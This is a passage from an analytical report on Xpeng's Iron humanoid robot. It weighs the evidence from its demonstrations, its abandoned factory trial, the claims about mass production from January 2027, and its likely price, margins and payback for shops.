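Creating the first two is much like programming a phone app, so a platform could quickly gain many of them. Turning a guide robot into a general worker would require new movements, which depend on the hands and on scarce data.

If one Iron learns to press a boot button, Xpeng can copy the new weights to every other Iron with the same hardware by over-the-air update. Each robot may still need to recalibrate, because motors differ slightly and fingertips wear. An update that improves one skill can also damage another, because both may depend on the same weights, so a careful customer would repeat its checks after each update.

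Xpeng promises that Iron will improve after customers buy it, and it has relevant experience from its cars. In September 2026, a compact version of VLA 2.0 reached customers' cars with a single Turing chip. By Xpeng's own measurements, drivers of those cars have since had to take control 28% less often per 100 km on small roads.

Xpeng also expects working robots to supply data for better models, and it calls mass production a key step towards this. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each recording eight hours a day, would collect 8,000 hours daily, sixteen times the amount used to train the arm model. But recordings from robots working as shop guides would mainly improve navigation and conversation. Training the hands would still depend on the data facility until Xpeng gives the robots jobs that involve using their hands.

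## What has Iron been shown to do?

In public, Iron has mostly walked short distances, answered questions and shaken hands. Its only known job that lasted months was tightening screws, and Xpeng gave up on using it for that. How much a demonstration proves depends on who chose the task, who was watching and how long it lasted.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company video or announcement | The robot managed something at least once | Factory work (2024), walk off the production line (September 2026) |
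| Rehearsed stage act | It managed it at a set time, in front of an audience | Catwalk (November 2025), mall appearance (January 2026, fell), speech (November 2026) |
| Open interaction | It can respond to people who choose what to say and do | Headquarters tour (November 2025, partly), press questions and motor show (November 2026) |
| Work over weeks | How reliable it is, how fast it wears out and what it costs | Screw-tightening (about a year, abandoned) |
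| Independent test | Results that the maker didn't select | None known |

### Company footage and stage acts

A company can film a robot repeatedly and show only a successful take. If the robot succeeds half the time, five takes have a 97% chance of including at least one success.

Xpeng says an Iron walked off its new production line in Guangzhou on 8 September 2026. The walk is evidence that a newly assembled robot could walk a short distance across a factory floor without falling. Xpeng also claimed that Iron can complete complex tasks without remote operation, but Humanoid.guide pointed out that the company published no task benchmarks, tests of autonomy or results from long periods of operation.

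A live performance is difficult because the robot gets only one attempt. Ngo (2026), in *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*, describes a fall at a Shenzhen shopping mall on 31 January 2026. Iron walked to the centre of the stage as choreographed, turned to the crowd, lifted an arm, lost its balance and fell on its face. It couldn't get up by itself and staff carried it away, according to The Standard's *Xpeng's first humanoid robot falls and fails to get up*.

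TechNode's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON falls at debut* (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng compared the fall to children learning to walk, and that an Xpeng vice-president said it had eased suspicions that Iron was a human performer. Neither remark explains it, and Notebookcheck described the cause as unclear. The weight of the arm alone shouldn't have made Iron fall. If a 3 kg arm moves its centre of mass 30 cm forward, the centre of mass of a 65 kg robot shifts by only 1.4 cm (3 × 30 ÷ 65). A robot with human-sized feet can shift its centre of mass several times that far before it tips. A fault in the balance software, a sensor or a motor seems more likely, though this is a guess.

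Xpeng replied that Iron had completed normal walks several times, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*. A few good walks are weak evidence of reliability. After n attempts without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

A robot that falls on 26% of its walks could still complete ten walks without a fall. To show that it falls less than once in a thousand walks, Xpeng would need about 3,000 walks without a fall.

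### The conversations said to be without remote control

After the 2025 catwalk, Xpeng shifted its research from walking to job skills, according to Gasgoo, so the demonstration at AI Day in November 2026 consisted mostly of talking. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that seven robots appeared and one walked on, gave a speech, chatted with He Xiaopeng and returned to its charging spot.

Journalists' questions are better evidence than the speech because Xpeng can't script an answer to a question it doesn't know in advance. According to 凤凰网科技, a foreign reporter asked in English where in Britain the robot would most like to travel, and Iron jokingly asked the press a question of its own. It's unclear from the accounts how Xpeng chose the questioners or whether it saw any questions beforehand.

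He Xiaopeng tested Iron's vision by asking what colour his clothes were. One 凤凰网科技 article reports that the robot identified the colour and responded. Another article from the same outlet, published twenty minutes earlier, quotes only Iron's comment that the outfit was "professional and appropriate". Iron may have named the colour as well, but the quoted reply isn't evidence that it could see, because it would fit almost anything a chief executive wears on stage.

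Xpeng said that the exchanges were not recorded in advance and that nobody controlled the robot remotely. Modern Robotics & A.I. noted that outsiders had no way to check this. The claim is plausible for the answers, since chatbots have handled open questions for years and Xpeng hardly needed a hidden operator to supply them. The claim is harder to judge for the movements, because software can play prepared gestures while the robot talks, and the walk back to the charger could follow a rehearsed route.

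An outsider could settle much of this in ten minutes by cutting every radio link except the emergency stop and choosing where the robot walks. Iron should pass this test if, as Xpeng says, it runs its models on board and can navigate offline.

A year earlier, Xpeng had been more specific about what was prepared. When an older Iron gave journalists a tour of the headquarters, the company said that only the product speeches were pre-programmed and that nobody was steering the robot. Electrek's reporter, who was there, thought the plan to use Iron as a guide in Xpeng's own stores looked very plausible. This is one of the better first-hand accounts, but the tour was in Xpeng's own building, where the robot could have practised as often as necessary.

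### Duty at the motor show

At the Guangzhou motor show, the public could approach the robots and say whatever they liked. Xpeng wanted to use the show to test skills including talking with several people, according to 凤凰网科技.

Iron seems to have struggled to talk with several people at once. A visitor who posts on Sina as 38号工位 found that it did much better when people queued and spoke to it one at a time than when a crowd talked at once. The visitor wasn't a critic, and had gone to the show mainly to see Iron after failing to get near it at AI Day. This weakness would matter in car showrooms, where couples and families often look at a car together and interrupt each other.

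Most of the contact was brief. The car blogger 车圈内参 described it as simple interaction and listed handshakes, high-fives and photographs.

凤凰网科技 reported that Iron and the human sales staff together closed an order for a P7 saloon on the opening day. When the customer asked for a compliment, Iron praised their taste and foresight, and it offered a handshake when it heard they were about to become an owner. The buyer said Iron presented the car quite professionally and sped up the decision, but that they had already intended to buy. One order doesn't show that Iron can sell cars, and the human staff may have done most of the selling.

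A reported mistake, if it happened, could be more informative than the sale. He Xiaopeng took Iron to the stand of Xiaomi, a rival maker of cars and phones, and on the way back Iron is supposed to have kept calling him Lei Jun, the name of Xiaomi's chief executive. The story appears in *何小鹏被机器人喊雷军* (2026), a Sina Finance article labelled as AI-generated from public information, so it needs confirmation from a better source. The article treats the mistake as proof that the robot was running live, and it would be decent evidence against a fixed script. It would also mean that Iron failed to recognise Xpeng's chairman two days after he told an audience that it remembers people once it has met them.

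The show was a harder test for Iron than the stage appearance, but these accounts don't give the number of failed conversations or how often an engineer stepped in. Without those numbers, nobody can tell from the show whether Iron could work a day in a shop without help.

### A year of tightening screws

Xpeng's factory trial is the longest known test of Iron at real work. At Xpeng's AI Day in November 2025, He Xiaopeng said the company had tried for a year to use the robot in its own car production. According to Electrek, Xpeng chose the human task it considered easiest to replace, tightening screws with a drill on the assembly line. The company concluded that this wouldn't be efficient at scale. The robot didn't perform as well as employees, and it compared especially poorly on cost because repairs and replacement parts were expensive.

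The task sounds ideal for a robot, since the drill does the turning and the screws are always in the same places. But the fingers have to hold a heavy, vibrating tool all day, and they are among the most delicate parts of the machine. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly wear can ruin the economics:

- A worker who costs 40 yuan an hour and tightens 200 screws in that time costs 0.20 yuan per screw.
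- A robot that works half as fast has to cost less than 20 yuan an hour to compete.
- If one hand costs 30,000 yuan and lasts 1,000 hours, it uses up 30 yuan an hour by itself, before any spending on electricity, maintenance or the rest of the robot.

In this example, even a robot as fast as the worker would leave only 10 yuan an hour for all other costs. A hand that lasted five times as long would leave much more, so the hands' durability may matter more to a factory than their dexterity.

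Like Xpeng's other admissions, this result deserves more trust than the demonstrations, but it is still only the company's summary. Electrek's account doesn't include the number of robots, their speed, the share of screws they tightened properly or the repair costs. The trial also predates the production version, which may be sturdier. He Xiaopeng didn't rule out factory work permanently. When pressed, he said industrial use was three to five years away.

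When Xpeng unveiled the first Iron in November 2024, it said that the robot was already working on the production line for the P7+ car. McKay, in *XPENG Unveils Iron Humanoid Robot, Already Operational in EV Factory*, took this as a sign that Iron was "not just a proof-of-concept". Judging by the dates, that robot was probably at the start of the trial that Xpeng later wrote off. The 2024 claim may therefore have been literally true, but it was misleading because people who heard it would assume that the robot was useful on the line.

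The same caution applies to Xpeng's description of the motor-show robots as "on duty", because a robot can be on duty and still cost more than the person it works beside. Xpeng found this in its own factory after about a year.

### The limits Xpeng admits

According to Gasgoo, He Xiaopeng admitted at AI Day in 2026 that Iron is splash-proof but not rain-proof and that its hands are at an early stage. Both limits are consistent with this record. Iron can accompany patrols on company premises, one of the first jobs in Xpeng's September announcement, only indoors or in dry weather, and its hands are not yet ready for many of the jobs that would justify giving it hands.

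His remark that Iron suits stable, repetitive tasks applies much better to a showroom than to an assembly line. Tightening screws is about as stable and repetitive as work gets, and repetition makes a task easier for the software because the situation hardly varies. But it also wears out the same few joints. A guide mostly repeats words, which doesn't cause that wear.

The promised software updates could improve the robot's grip or its conversation in a crowd, but they can't make its body waterproof or its finger joints last longer.

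### Has anyone outside Xpeng tested Iron?

No outside organization is known to have tested Iron. Modern Robotics & A.I. had seen no independent testing of Xpeng's figures when it updated its article on 5 December 2026. The closest thing to an outside test is Yole Group's analysis of the Turing chip, but that chip was taken from a car, and the analysis doesn't cover what a robot can do with it.

Xpeng says each robot must pass more than 1,000 whole-machine tests to automotive standards before it leaves the factory, according to 凤凰网科技. Such tests are good for catching faults like a loose cable or a weak motor, but they don't show whether the robot can do a guide's job. Xpeng also runs the tests itself and decides what counts as a pass.

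### What would a good test measure?

He Xiaopeng has described the hard part as building robots that don't need constant human help and still pay their way. Both halves of that can be measured, starting with how long the robot works without help:

average unaided time = hours worked ÷ number of interventions

Suppose Iron works an eight-hour shift and needs help four times, for five minutes each. It works unaided for about two hours at a time on average and takes up 20 minutes of a helper's day, so in theory one helper could look after 24 robots. But if someone has to stand next to each robot in case it falls, the robots save no labour, however rarely they need help. A test should therefore record the time people spend watching as well as helping.

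The tester also has to define beforehand what counts as an intervention. An engineer restarting the software clearly counts, as does a remote operator picking a route around an obstacle. A salesperson repeating the customer's question more slowly arguably counts too. If the tester counts only physical rescues, the robot will seem to need much less help during the same shift.

The test has to count completed tasks as well as unaided time, because an idle robot needs no help. Some of the tasks should be ones the robot has never practised, chosen by an outsider and kept secret until the day. A showroom guide, for example, could face a car with the boot button in an unfamiliar place, a rearranged floor or a customer who changes their mind halfway through a tour. If Iron opened the boot of a familiar car 98 times out of 100 but managed only 60 with a new model, it would have learned to open that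 car's boot rather than the general skill.

### Why 99% is not enough

A success rate of 99% sounds excellent, but a shop robot does many things in a day. Suppose Iron carries out 200 tasks, such as answering a question or leading someone to a car. Over 8.2 hours of work, the most its charging figures allow in a ten-hour day, that is one task every two and a half minutes. If each task succeeds with the same probability p and failures are independent, then:

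share of days without a failure = p^200

| Success per task | Average failures per day | Days without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | almost none |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.97% | about 0.05 | about 95% |

A robot that attempts 200 tasks a day and succeeds at 99% of them fails twice on an average day, and only about one day in eight passes without a failure. For 95% of days to be free of failures, it can fail only about once in 3,900 tasks. That means removing more than 97% of the failures that remain at 99%, which is usually much harder than reaching 99%.

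Real failures tend to cluster, for example on a crowded Saturday, so the same daily average would mean more days without any failure but worse bad days. The type of failure also matters, because a shop would hardly mind two misheard questions a day but would end the trial if the robot fell twice a day.

Retrying after a failure can help more than improving precision. If Iron notices a failure and tries again, and each attempt is 99% reliable, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 tasks, and 98% of days are free of unresolved failures. Retrying works for a misheard question or a missed button, but not for a dropped glass. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first, which is optimistic if the problem is background noise or a worn finger.

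To prove such a high success rate, Iron would have to complete about 11,700 tasks in a row without a failure, by the 3 ÷ n rule. At 200 tasks a day, that would take one robot 58 days, or the eight robots Xpeng took to the motor show a little over a week. The shop trials planned for early 2027 could easily include that many tasks, but Xpeng would have to record every failure and let someone else check the count.

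## What does "mass production in January 2027" mean?

From January 2027, Xpeng's factory is due to build the robots needed for its shop trials, all with the same body and assembled from a fixed list of parts. Xpeng didn't say in the announcement how many it will build.

### From prototype to customer

"Mass production" has no agreed threshold. A company can use the phrase for its first factory-built robot or for thousands a month, so it helps to separate the stages of production.

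| Stage | What happens | Iron in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Engineers build a few robots, largely by hand, and keep changing the design | Done, over eight generations |
| Validated first unit | The factory builds a robot with its production equipment, and the robot passes the checks | Done, according to Xpeng |
| Series assembly | The factory repeats one design | Due in January 2027 |
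| Steady output | The factory makes a predictable number each month at stable quality | Target: from mid or late 2027 |
| Delivery | Customers outside Xpeng receive robots and use them | Some time after the launch in the second quarter of 2027 |

He Xiaopeng said at AI Day that the first Iron had passed production validation, Gasgoo reported. *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* (孙, 2026) reports that Xpeng has also signed agreements with its chosen parts suppliers. This is real progress, because changing a part after such an agreement usually takes time and money.

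Some reports had Iron in mass production as early as September, after one robot walked off the new line. Live Science used the phrase in its headline, and Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) described a leap from research to "full-scale manufacturing". Xpeng's own release announced only a transition to serial production and put the start of mass production at the end of the year. Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* pointed out that one robot walking off a line is not mass production.

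According to DoNews' *9527号IRON，为什么是何小鹏写给小鹏机器人的"逆袭宣言* (2026), that robot's number, 9527, comes from Hong Kong cinema, where it is best known as the number of a lowly servant in a 1993 comedy. The number doesn't mean that 9,526 other robots came before this one.

It is also unclear whether the September robot had the final design. 凤凰网科技 listed it with the height and weight of the 2024 version, not those of the robot at AI Day. The outlet may have copied an old data sheet. If it didn't, the robot that walked off the line was closer to a late prototype than to the first unit of a production run.

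### How the target moved

In November 2025, He Xiaopeng said that large-scale production would begin by the end of 2026, as Monika reported. Xpeng was then on the seventh generation of the robot and planned to mass-produce the eighth, according to StatementDog's *Xpeng Inc (XPEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The company repeated the year-end target on its August 2026 earnings call and again when it opened the production line in September.

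Accounts of the next earnings call, on 16 November, differ slightly. 孙 reports that Xpeng was preparing for hardware mass production at the end of the year, while Yicai Global's *Xpeng Gains Despite Widening Loss in Third Quarter* (2026) gives 1 January. The dates are a day apart, and 1 January is a public holiday in China, so the difference hardly matters. At AI Day nine days later, the target was simply "January".

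The start of mass production has slipped by a month at most, which is very little for a new kind of product, but the expected output has changed much more. In July 2026, Xpeng said it expected to produce more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of the year (Ren, 2026, *Race against Tesla*). By September, 凤凰网科技 was reporting the same number as a target for monthly capacity, which is what a line could make at full speed with no parts shortages. The roadmap that Gasgoo reported from AI Day gives dates but no volumes. Xpeng could therefore keep its November promise by building a few dozen robots in January, although that would be far below its July forecast.

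The word "hardware" also narrows the promise. Earlier announcements referred to mass production or large-scale production without that qualifier. The new phrase covers the robot's body and leaves open how much the software will be able to do. This is at least consistent with He Xiaopeng's statement on the November call that the biggest challenge of the next two years is to make a safe, high-quality robot that can work in many different business settings.

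### Launch in spring, sales abroad later

The second-quarter launch is compatible with the global sales planned for the second half of 2027 if the launch is for businesses in China and the later sales are for other countries. Gasgoo lists a commercial launch followed by a global rollout. The launch may still come before any deliveries, since car makers often present a model and take orders weeks before the first customer receives one. The roadmap doesn't give a date for the first delivery of an Iron.

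A Xinhua Finance report on 东方财富网 dates the official launch to February instead. This is probably a mistake, since the Chinese terms for "February" and "second quarter" both begin with "two".

Faisal (2026) adds in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that Xpeng plans to deliver a next-generation humanoid in the second half of 2027. He may have confused these deliveries with the global rollout of the current Iron. If he is right, buyers abroad could receive a different robot from the one that goes into production in January, and Xpeng would have to adapt its new production line within months.

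### The factory

Xpeng says machines carry out more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes on its new line in Guangzhou. DoNews reports that the line has no hoists or conveyor belts. It isn't clear from the descriptions how a half-built Iron moves between workstations, though self-driving carts would be an obvious solution.

Most humanoid makers have relied on small batches and partly manual assembly, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). This was sensible because, as a column on DoNews explains, engineers can assemble and calibrate each robot by hand when orders are few and the design keeps changing, whereas a company with an automated line might have to rebuild it repeatedly. But automation makes the robots more consistent and records each step, so engineers can trace a fault to its source. Xpeng has accepted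 the risk of repeated rebuilds, though it has not yet shown that outside customers want the robot in large numbers.

Some accounts claim more automation than Xpeng's 80% figure. Gasgoo's report from AI Day mentions a "fully automated assembly line", and 凤凰网科技 describes automation from parts to the complete robot. Xpeng's figure is more credible, though the company doesn't define a "core" process. If there are 50 core processes, people could still be doing nearly ten, and those might limit the speed of the whole line. The manual steps likely include fitting the wiring and the soft skin, because machines handle flexible materials badly.

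DoNews also reports that more than 85% of the robot's supply chain can overlap with the one for Xpeng's cars. The figure could be a share of suppliers or part types, but it is unlikely to be a share of cost, because most of the robot's cost is in its hands and joint modules, which cars don't have.

### One robot every 2.5 minutes

At full capacity the line would finish a robot every two and a half minutes, according to Faisal. Xpeng's September release doesn't include this rate, and Faisal's article is a weak source. It reports that Xpeng has its first purchase order, "tied to the P7", which looks like a garbled version of the car sale that Iron helped with at the Guangzhou motor show.

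The rate does fit what He Xiaopeng told investors in August. On one eight-hour shift, 250 days a year, it gives:

- **Per hour:** 60 ÷ 2.5 = 24 robots
- **Per shift:** 24 × 8 = 192
- **Per year:** 192 × 250 = 48,000, or 4,000 a month

On the August call, he forecast output of several thousand robots a month from the middle or second half of 2027, according to StatementDog's *Xpeng Inc (XPEV) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It is therefore plausible that Xpeng designed the line to build one robot every 2.5 minutes. The older target of 1,000 a month would need only one every ten minutes on the same shift.

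Assembly is only part of the work, because each Iron also has to go through its 1,000 or more factory tests. The number of robots in testing at any moment is:

robots in testing = robots arriving per hour × hours each one spends there

If each test took a minute and the tests ran one after another, testing a robot would take almost 17 hours, and about 400 robots would be in testing at once. Many of the tests probably take seconds or run at the same time, so the actual number of robots in testing should be much lower. But a line this fast still needs a large test area, and if the tests take longer than planned, finished robots will pile up waiting to be tested.

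Output in 2027 will almost certainly be well below 48,000. If Xpeng built 100 robots a month through June and 500 in July, then raised the monthly rate by 500 each month to reach 3,000 in December, it would meet the August forecast but make only about 11,000 robots in the year.

### What slows the climb to full output?

Manufacturers call the increase in output from the first units to the full production rate a ramp. He Xiaopeng told investors that quality limits the ramp at first and sales limit it later.

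The joints show why quality comes first. Iron has 76 degrees of freedom, so 1,000 robots a month need up to 76,000 working joint drives (fewer if some finger joints share a motor). One bad drive is enough to hold back a robot. If each passes its check independently with the same probability, the share of robots with no faulty drive is that probability to the power of 76:

| Each drive passes | Robots with no faulty drive | Robots needing repair per hour, at 24 an hour |
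|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47% | about 13 |
| 99.9% | 93% | about 2 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 0.2 |

Manufacturers call the middle column the first-pass yield, and the DoNews article lists it among the figures that will decide whether humanoids reach the market. If each drive had a 99% chance of working, more than half of the robots would need repair after assembly. If each repair took an hour, Xpeng would need about 13 repair benches running all the time. Testing each drive before assembly avoids many of these repairs, but the supplier or the parts department then has to find the faults.

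The hands are the most likely bottleneck. They pack more than half of the robot's joints into a very small space, and each robot needs two. If a hand took 40 minutes to assemble and calibrate (an invented figure), each robot would need 80 minutes of work on its hands, and a line that finishes a robot every 2.5 minutes would need 32 stations for hands alone. A shortage at those stations would slow the whole factory.

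If each of the robot's 1,500 touch-sensing points works with a probability of 99.99%, about 14% of robots will still have at least one dead point. A dead point on the thigh hardly matters, but one on a fingertip could ruin the grip. Xpeng therefore has to decide which faults it will tolerate and find the others before it puts the skin on, or else take the skin off again.

Repairing robots already in use takes parts that could go into new ones. In the factory trial, repairs and replacement parts were one of the main reasons Iron wasn't economical. If a pair of hands lasts 1,000 working hours and a robot works 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of 12,000 robots would need 3,000 replacement pairs a month. That is three times as many as a factory needs to build 1,000 new robots a month. Robots working as shop guides use their hands lightly, so their hands should last much longer, but robots that carry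 things all day would have the same problem.

Memory chips could also be a constraint. Xpeng's managers named rising memory chip prices as a cost problem for 2027, and a robot that runs large models on board needs a lot of memory.

Xpeng's cars suggest how an increase in Iron production might go. The MONA L03, a small SUV, drew record orders after its launch in July 2026, but He Xiaopeng said in August that bad weather and supply problems had held back deliveries. Xpeng added a second shift, and in October it delivered more than 20,000 L03s, according to DoNews. The recovery shows that Xpeng can organise suppliers and workers at short notice, but the company had been building cars for eight years by then. He Xiaopeng says an advanced humanoid is at least 20 times as difficult as a smart electric car.

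If production starts slowly, Xpeng's own showrooms can take all the robots, but the company will need outside buyers almost as soon as the line runs well. Xpeng hopes to have more than 1,000 sales outlets abroad in 2027. If each took two Irons, a line making 4,000 a month would supply them all in about two weeks.

### A million a year by 2030

Xpeng's most ambitious forecast is a million robots a year by 2030. Ren's article could be read as giving a running total, but Yicai Global's *Xpeng’s Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%* (2025), which reports on the November 2025 earnings call, makes clear that the target is yearly. That is harder to meet than a running total because earlier years don't count towards it.

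If each line finishes one robot every 2.5 minutes, making a million a year would take 21 lines working one shift a day, or almost five running nonstop. Output would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year for three years to reach a million from the 11,000 robots in the example for 2027.

Xpeng's reported quarterly figures and its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about 455,000 cars for 2026. Its robot target is more than twice that, and it plans to reach it in half the time the car figure took, though it hasn't yet sold a robot to anyone.

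On the November 2026 call, He Xiaopeng offered a less extreme benchmark, saying that Iron could outsell popular high-end cars. Xpeng delivered more than 20,000 of its GX luxury SUVs in the third quarter, or about 80,000 at a yearly rate. One line could make that many robots on two shifts if it really makes one every 2.5 minutes. Matching the GX would be an extraordinary success for a humanoid robot, but it would be only 8% of the 2030 target of a million. That target is better understood as a statement of ambition than as a production plan.

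### What do other makers count?

Makers publish different kinds of figures, so a ranking by number alone would be misleading.

Tesla has mainly published forecasts. Elon Musk predicted about 10,000 Optimus robots for 2026, but in January he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek. Production at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, was not due to begin until around September, and Musk expected it to be "quite slow". Tesla had not sold any of the robots by July. In September, Richman (2026) reported in *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* that Musk was targeting 2027 for the robot. Xpeng and Tesla are thus at a similar stage, though Xpeng's delay has so far been shorter.

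Other Chinese makers are well ahead of both in numbers. AGIBOT (2026), a company founded in 2023, announced in January that it had shipped 5,000 robots. The release also refers to the 5,000th "mass-produced humanoid" and to "thousands of units deployed", without distinguishing between robots made, shipped and in use. AGIBOT's range includes half-size robots for entertainment and research, and the release doesn't break the total down by model.

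Unitree's figures are clearer. The company said it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and produced more than 6,500, excluding wheeled robots. The difference of about 1,000 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. UBTech, which sells humanoids to factories, has publicised the value of its orders, which passed 1 billion yuan in 2025. An order can take a long time to become a working robot, and the customer may cancel it.

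| Maker | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Xpeng | 1,000 a month (2026), several thousand a month (2027) | Targets |
| Tesla | about 10,000 in 2026 | A forecast, since abandoned |
| AgiBot | 5,000 by January 2026 | Robots made and shipped since 2023, several models |
| Unitree | over 5,500 in 2025 | Humanoids delivered, none on wheels |
| UBTech | over 1 billion yuan in 2025 | Orders |

Unitree's G1 is also much smaller and cheaper than Iron, so a thousand G1s are easier to build and sell than a thousand Irons. These totals show that a Chinese company can make several thousand humanoids in a year, but they are weaker evidence that any company can make that many full-size robots with 21 degrees of freedom in each hand.

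He Xiaopeng promised investors in August that Xpeng would report "authentic and genuine" figures for robot sales and deliveries, as it does for its cars. The first Irons will go to Xpeng's own stores, so the promise will mean most if the company reports those robots separately from the ones outside customers have paid for.

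## What will Iron cost, and who is expected to buy it?

Iron will cost more than 300,000 yuan (about US$45,000) in China, He Xiaopeng told Bloomberg in an interview published on 1 December 2026. 凤凰网's *何小鹏：未来3到5年小鹏人形机器人赚的钱将超过汽车主业* (2026) reports that he also expects a profit margin of about 50% and expects robots to earn more profit than cars within three to five years. Xpeng hasn't sold a robot yet, so all three are forecasts.

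### The price

"More than 300,000 yuan" is a lower limit. Xpeng will announce detailed prices when it launches Iron in 2027, according to Gasgoo. He Xiaopeng put the robot in the same price range as the GX, Xpeng's luxury SUV.

Five days earlier, co-president Brian Gu had hinted at a lower price, telling Bloomberg TV that Iron could cost close to the median selling price of an electric car, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Xpeng's third-quarter results list revenue of 24.28 billion yuan and deliveries of 118,390 cars. That is about 205,000 yuan per car even if all the revenue came from cars, so at He Xiaopeng's price Iron would cost at least 46% more than Xpeng's average car. Gu may have had foreign markets in mind, where electric cars tend to cost more. He Xiaopeng's figure is newer and more specific, so it is the better guide for China.

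Iron will cost more than twice as much as Unitree's smaller G1 with five-finger hands. UBTech charges between 119,800 and 990,000 yuan for its lifelike "bionic" robots, according to a headline in 孙's newspaper, so Iron's price isn't unusual for the industry.

### What does a 50% margin mean?

The reports don't specify which margin He Xiaopeng meant, but it was almost certainly the gross margin:

gross margin = (price − cost of making the product) ÷ price

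Gross margin leaves out the costs of research, marketing and administration, which net margin includes. He Xiaopeng said the robot margin would be nearly four times that of the car business. Xpeng's gross margin on cars was 13.1% in the third quarter, so a 50% robot margin would be 3.8 times as high. The company as a whole made a net loss of 870 million yuan, so comparing net margins would make little sense.

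If Iron sells for 300,000 yuan at a 50% gross margin, each robot costs 150,000 yuan to make and leaves 150,000 yuan for everything else. Research alone costs Xpeng nearly 3 billion yuan this year, so it would have to sell about 20,000 robots to cover that, almost twice the 11,000 in the earlier example of a slow start in 2027.

He Xiaopeng expects good profits in the first year after deliveries begin, according to 东方财富网. If he means gross profit, Xpeng only has to keep production costs down, but a profit after research costs would also require selling far more robots than a normal first year would allow.

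Competition could also cut the margin to 25%, if rivals forced the price down to 200,000 yuan and the robot still cost 150,000 to make. On the November earnings call, He Xiaopeng named hardware, the ability to make and sell robots at scale, and varied, high-quality data as Xpeng's main protection against competitors, according to 金融界's *何小鹏：明年Q2将面向外部商业客户发布小鹏IRON* (2026). But Xpeng still trails AgiBot and Unitree in manufacturing.

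### Could robots earn more than cars?

If all of Xpeng's third-quarter revenue had come from cars, a 13.1% margin would have produced about 3.2 billion yuan of gross profit, or 12.7 billion over a year. Xpeng would need to sell about 85,000 Irons a year to match that. The actual number of Irons is somewhat lower because part of the revenue comes from other business, but it will rise if car sales keep growing, and Xpeng delivered a record 60,041 cars in November.

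Demand is a bigger obstacle than factory capacity. He Xiaopeng said the world market for advanced robots may be only tens of thousands a year, so 85,000 Irons could exceed the entire current market. Xpeng's forecast depends on the market growing enough in five years, which is possible. He Xiaopeng says he is extremely optimistic about robots in the long term but cautious in the short term.

Weak car profits would make the target easier to reach. He Xiaopeng expects the next year or two to be very hard for car makers, according to 信報's *小鵬料機械人利潤5年內超過汽車*. If the car business loses money, even a small robot business could earn more net profit, and Xpeng could meet the target without robots being a great success.

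### Software, tokens and skills

He Xiaopeng doesn't think one-off robot sales can support lasting growth, so customers will also pay subscriptions for software and a per-token charge for using the AI models. A robot would then cost more to run the more it talks.

AI companies usually charge for tokens because their own data centres do the computing. Iron does most of its computing on its own chips, which the customer has already bought and pays to power. Xpeng would therefore be charging mainly for the use of its model, and some customers may object to paying for that by the token. A shop could budget more easily for a flat monthly fee.

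Xpeng also plans a Skills Store and a Model Store, where partners can sell what they develop. For example, a firm that teaches Iron to lead tours of one museum could sell the skill to other museums. Phone makers typically keep a share of app sales, and Xpeng will probably take a share too, but it hasn't announced a percentage.

He Xiaopeng has said that software can make up half of a robot's cost, compared with 10% of a car's, while early robot hardware will have a cost structure close to a car's, according to 凤凰网. Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, so its share depends heavily on the number of robots. Suppose the hardware costs 150,000 yuan per robot and Xpeng spends 1.5 billion yuan a year on robot software (an invented figure):

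| Robots a year | Software cost per robot | Software's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150,000 yuan | 50% |
| 100,000 | 15,000 yuan | 9% |

In this example, a robot made in large numbers has about the same software share as a car, so the difference He Xiaopeng describes may come partly from how few robots Xpeng will make at first.

The example also shows that Xpeng could earn a 50% gross margin and have nothing left after paying for software. Companies usually count software development as research, which gross margin leaves out. At 10,000 robots a year, Xpeng would make 150,000 yuan of gross profit on each robot and spend all of it on software.

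### Who are the buyers?

Xpeng plans to supply about 98% of its robots to outside commercial partners. Modern Robotics & A.I. contrasts these partners with consumers, but 东方财富网 and 信報 contrast them with Xpeng's own operations. The figure therefore means Xpeng plans to keep about 2% for itself, and it doesn't rule out some later sales to households.

This fits the plan to start in Xpeng's own stores. Two percent of 11,000 robots would be 220, plenty for a trial.

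He Xiaopeng says that guiding customers in shops and visitors in museums makes more economic sense today than industrial work, which should follow gradually. 凤凰网 adds that service jobs are more structured and quicker to set up, so they bring in money sooner and provide data for industrial jobs later. The failed trial with screws casts doubt on the claim that service jobs are more structured.

A better explanation is that the two kinds of customer pay for different things. A factory mainly compares the robot's speed and cost with a worker's. A shop may also value the attention a robot attracts, and a museum may value a guide who speaks more than ten languages. But a museum can already offer many languages with a far cheaper audio guide, so Iron has to answer questions well enough, or draw enough visitors, to justify its higher price.

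### Would a shop get its money back?

A simple estimate divides the price by what the robot saves each year:

payback time = price ÷ (labour cost saved − running costs)

Apart from the price, the costs below are assumptions, including the wage:

- **Robot:** 300,000 yuan, with a life of five years.
- **Running costs:** 30,000 yuan a year for upkeep and 18,000 for the subscription, or 48,000 in total.
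- **Human guide:** 96,000 yuan a year, including social insurance, for 250 eight-hour days.

Based on Xpeng's charging figures, Iron could work at most about 8.2 hours in a ten-hour shop day. Over 360 days that is roughly 2,950 hours, the same as 1.5 human guides, who would cost 144,000 yuan in total. A shop that needs only one guide would save less. The last three rows subtract the cost of an employee who must stay with the robot for part of its working time.

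| Situation | Labour cost saved per year | Left after running costs | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one guide, no helper | 96,000 yuan | 48,000 yuan | 6.3 years |
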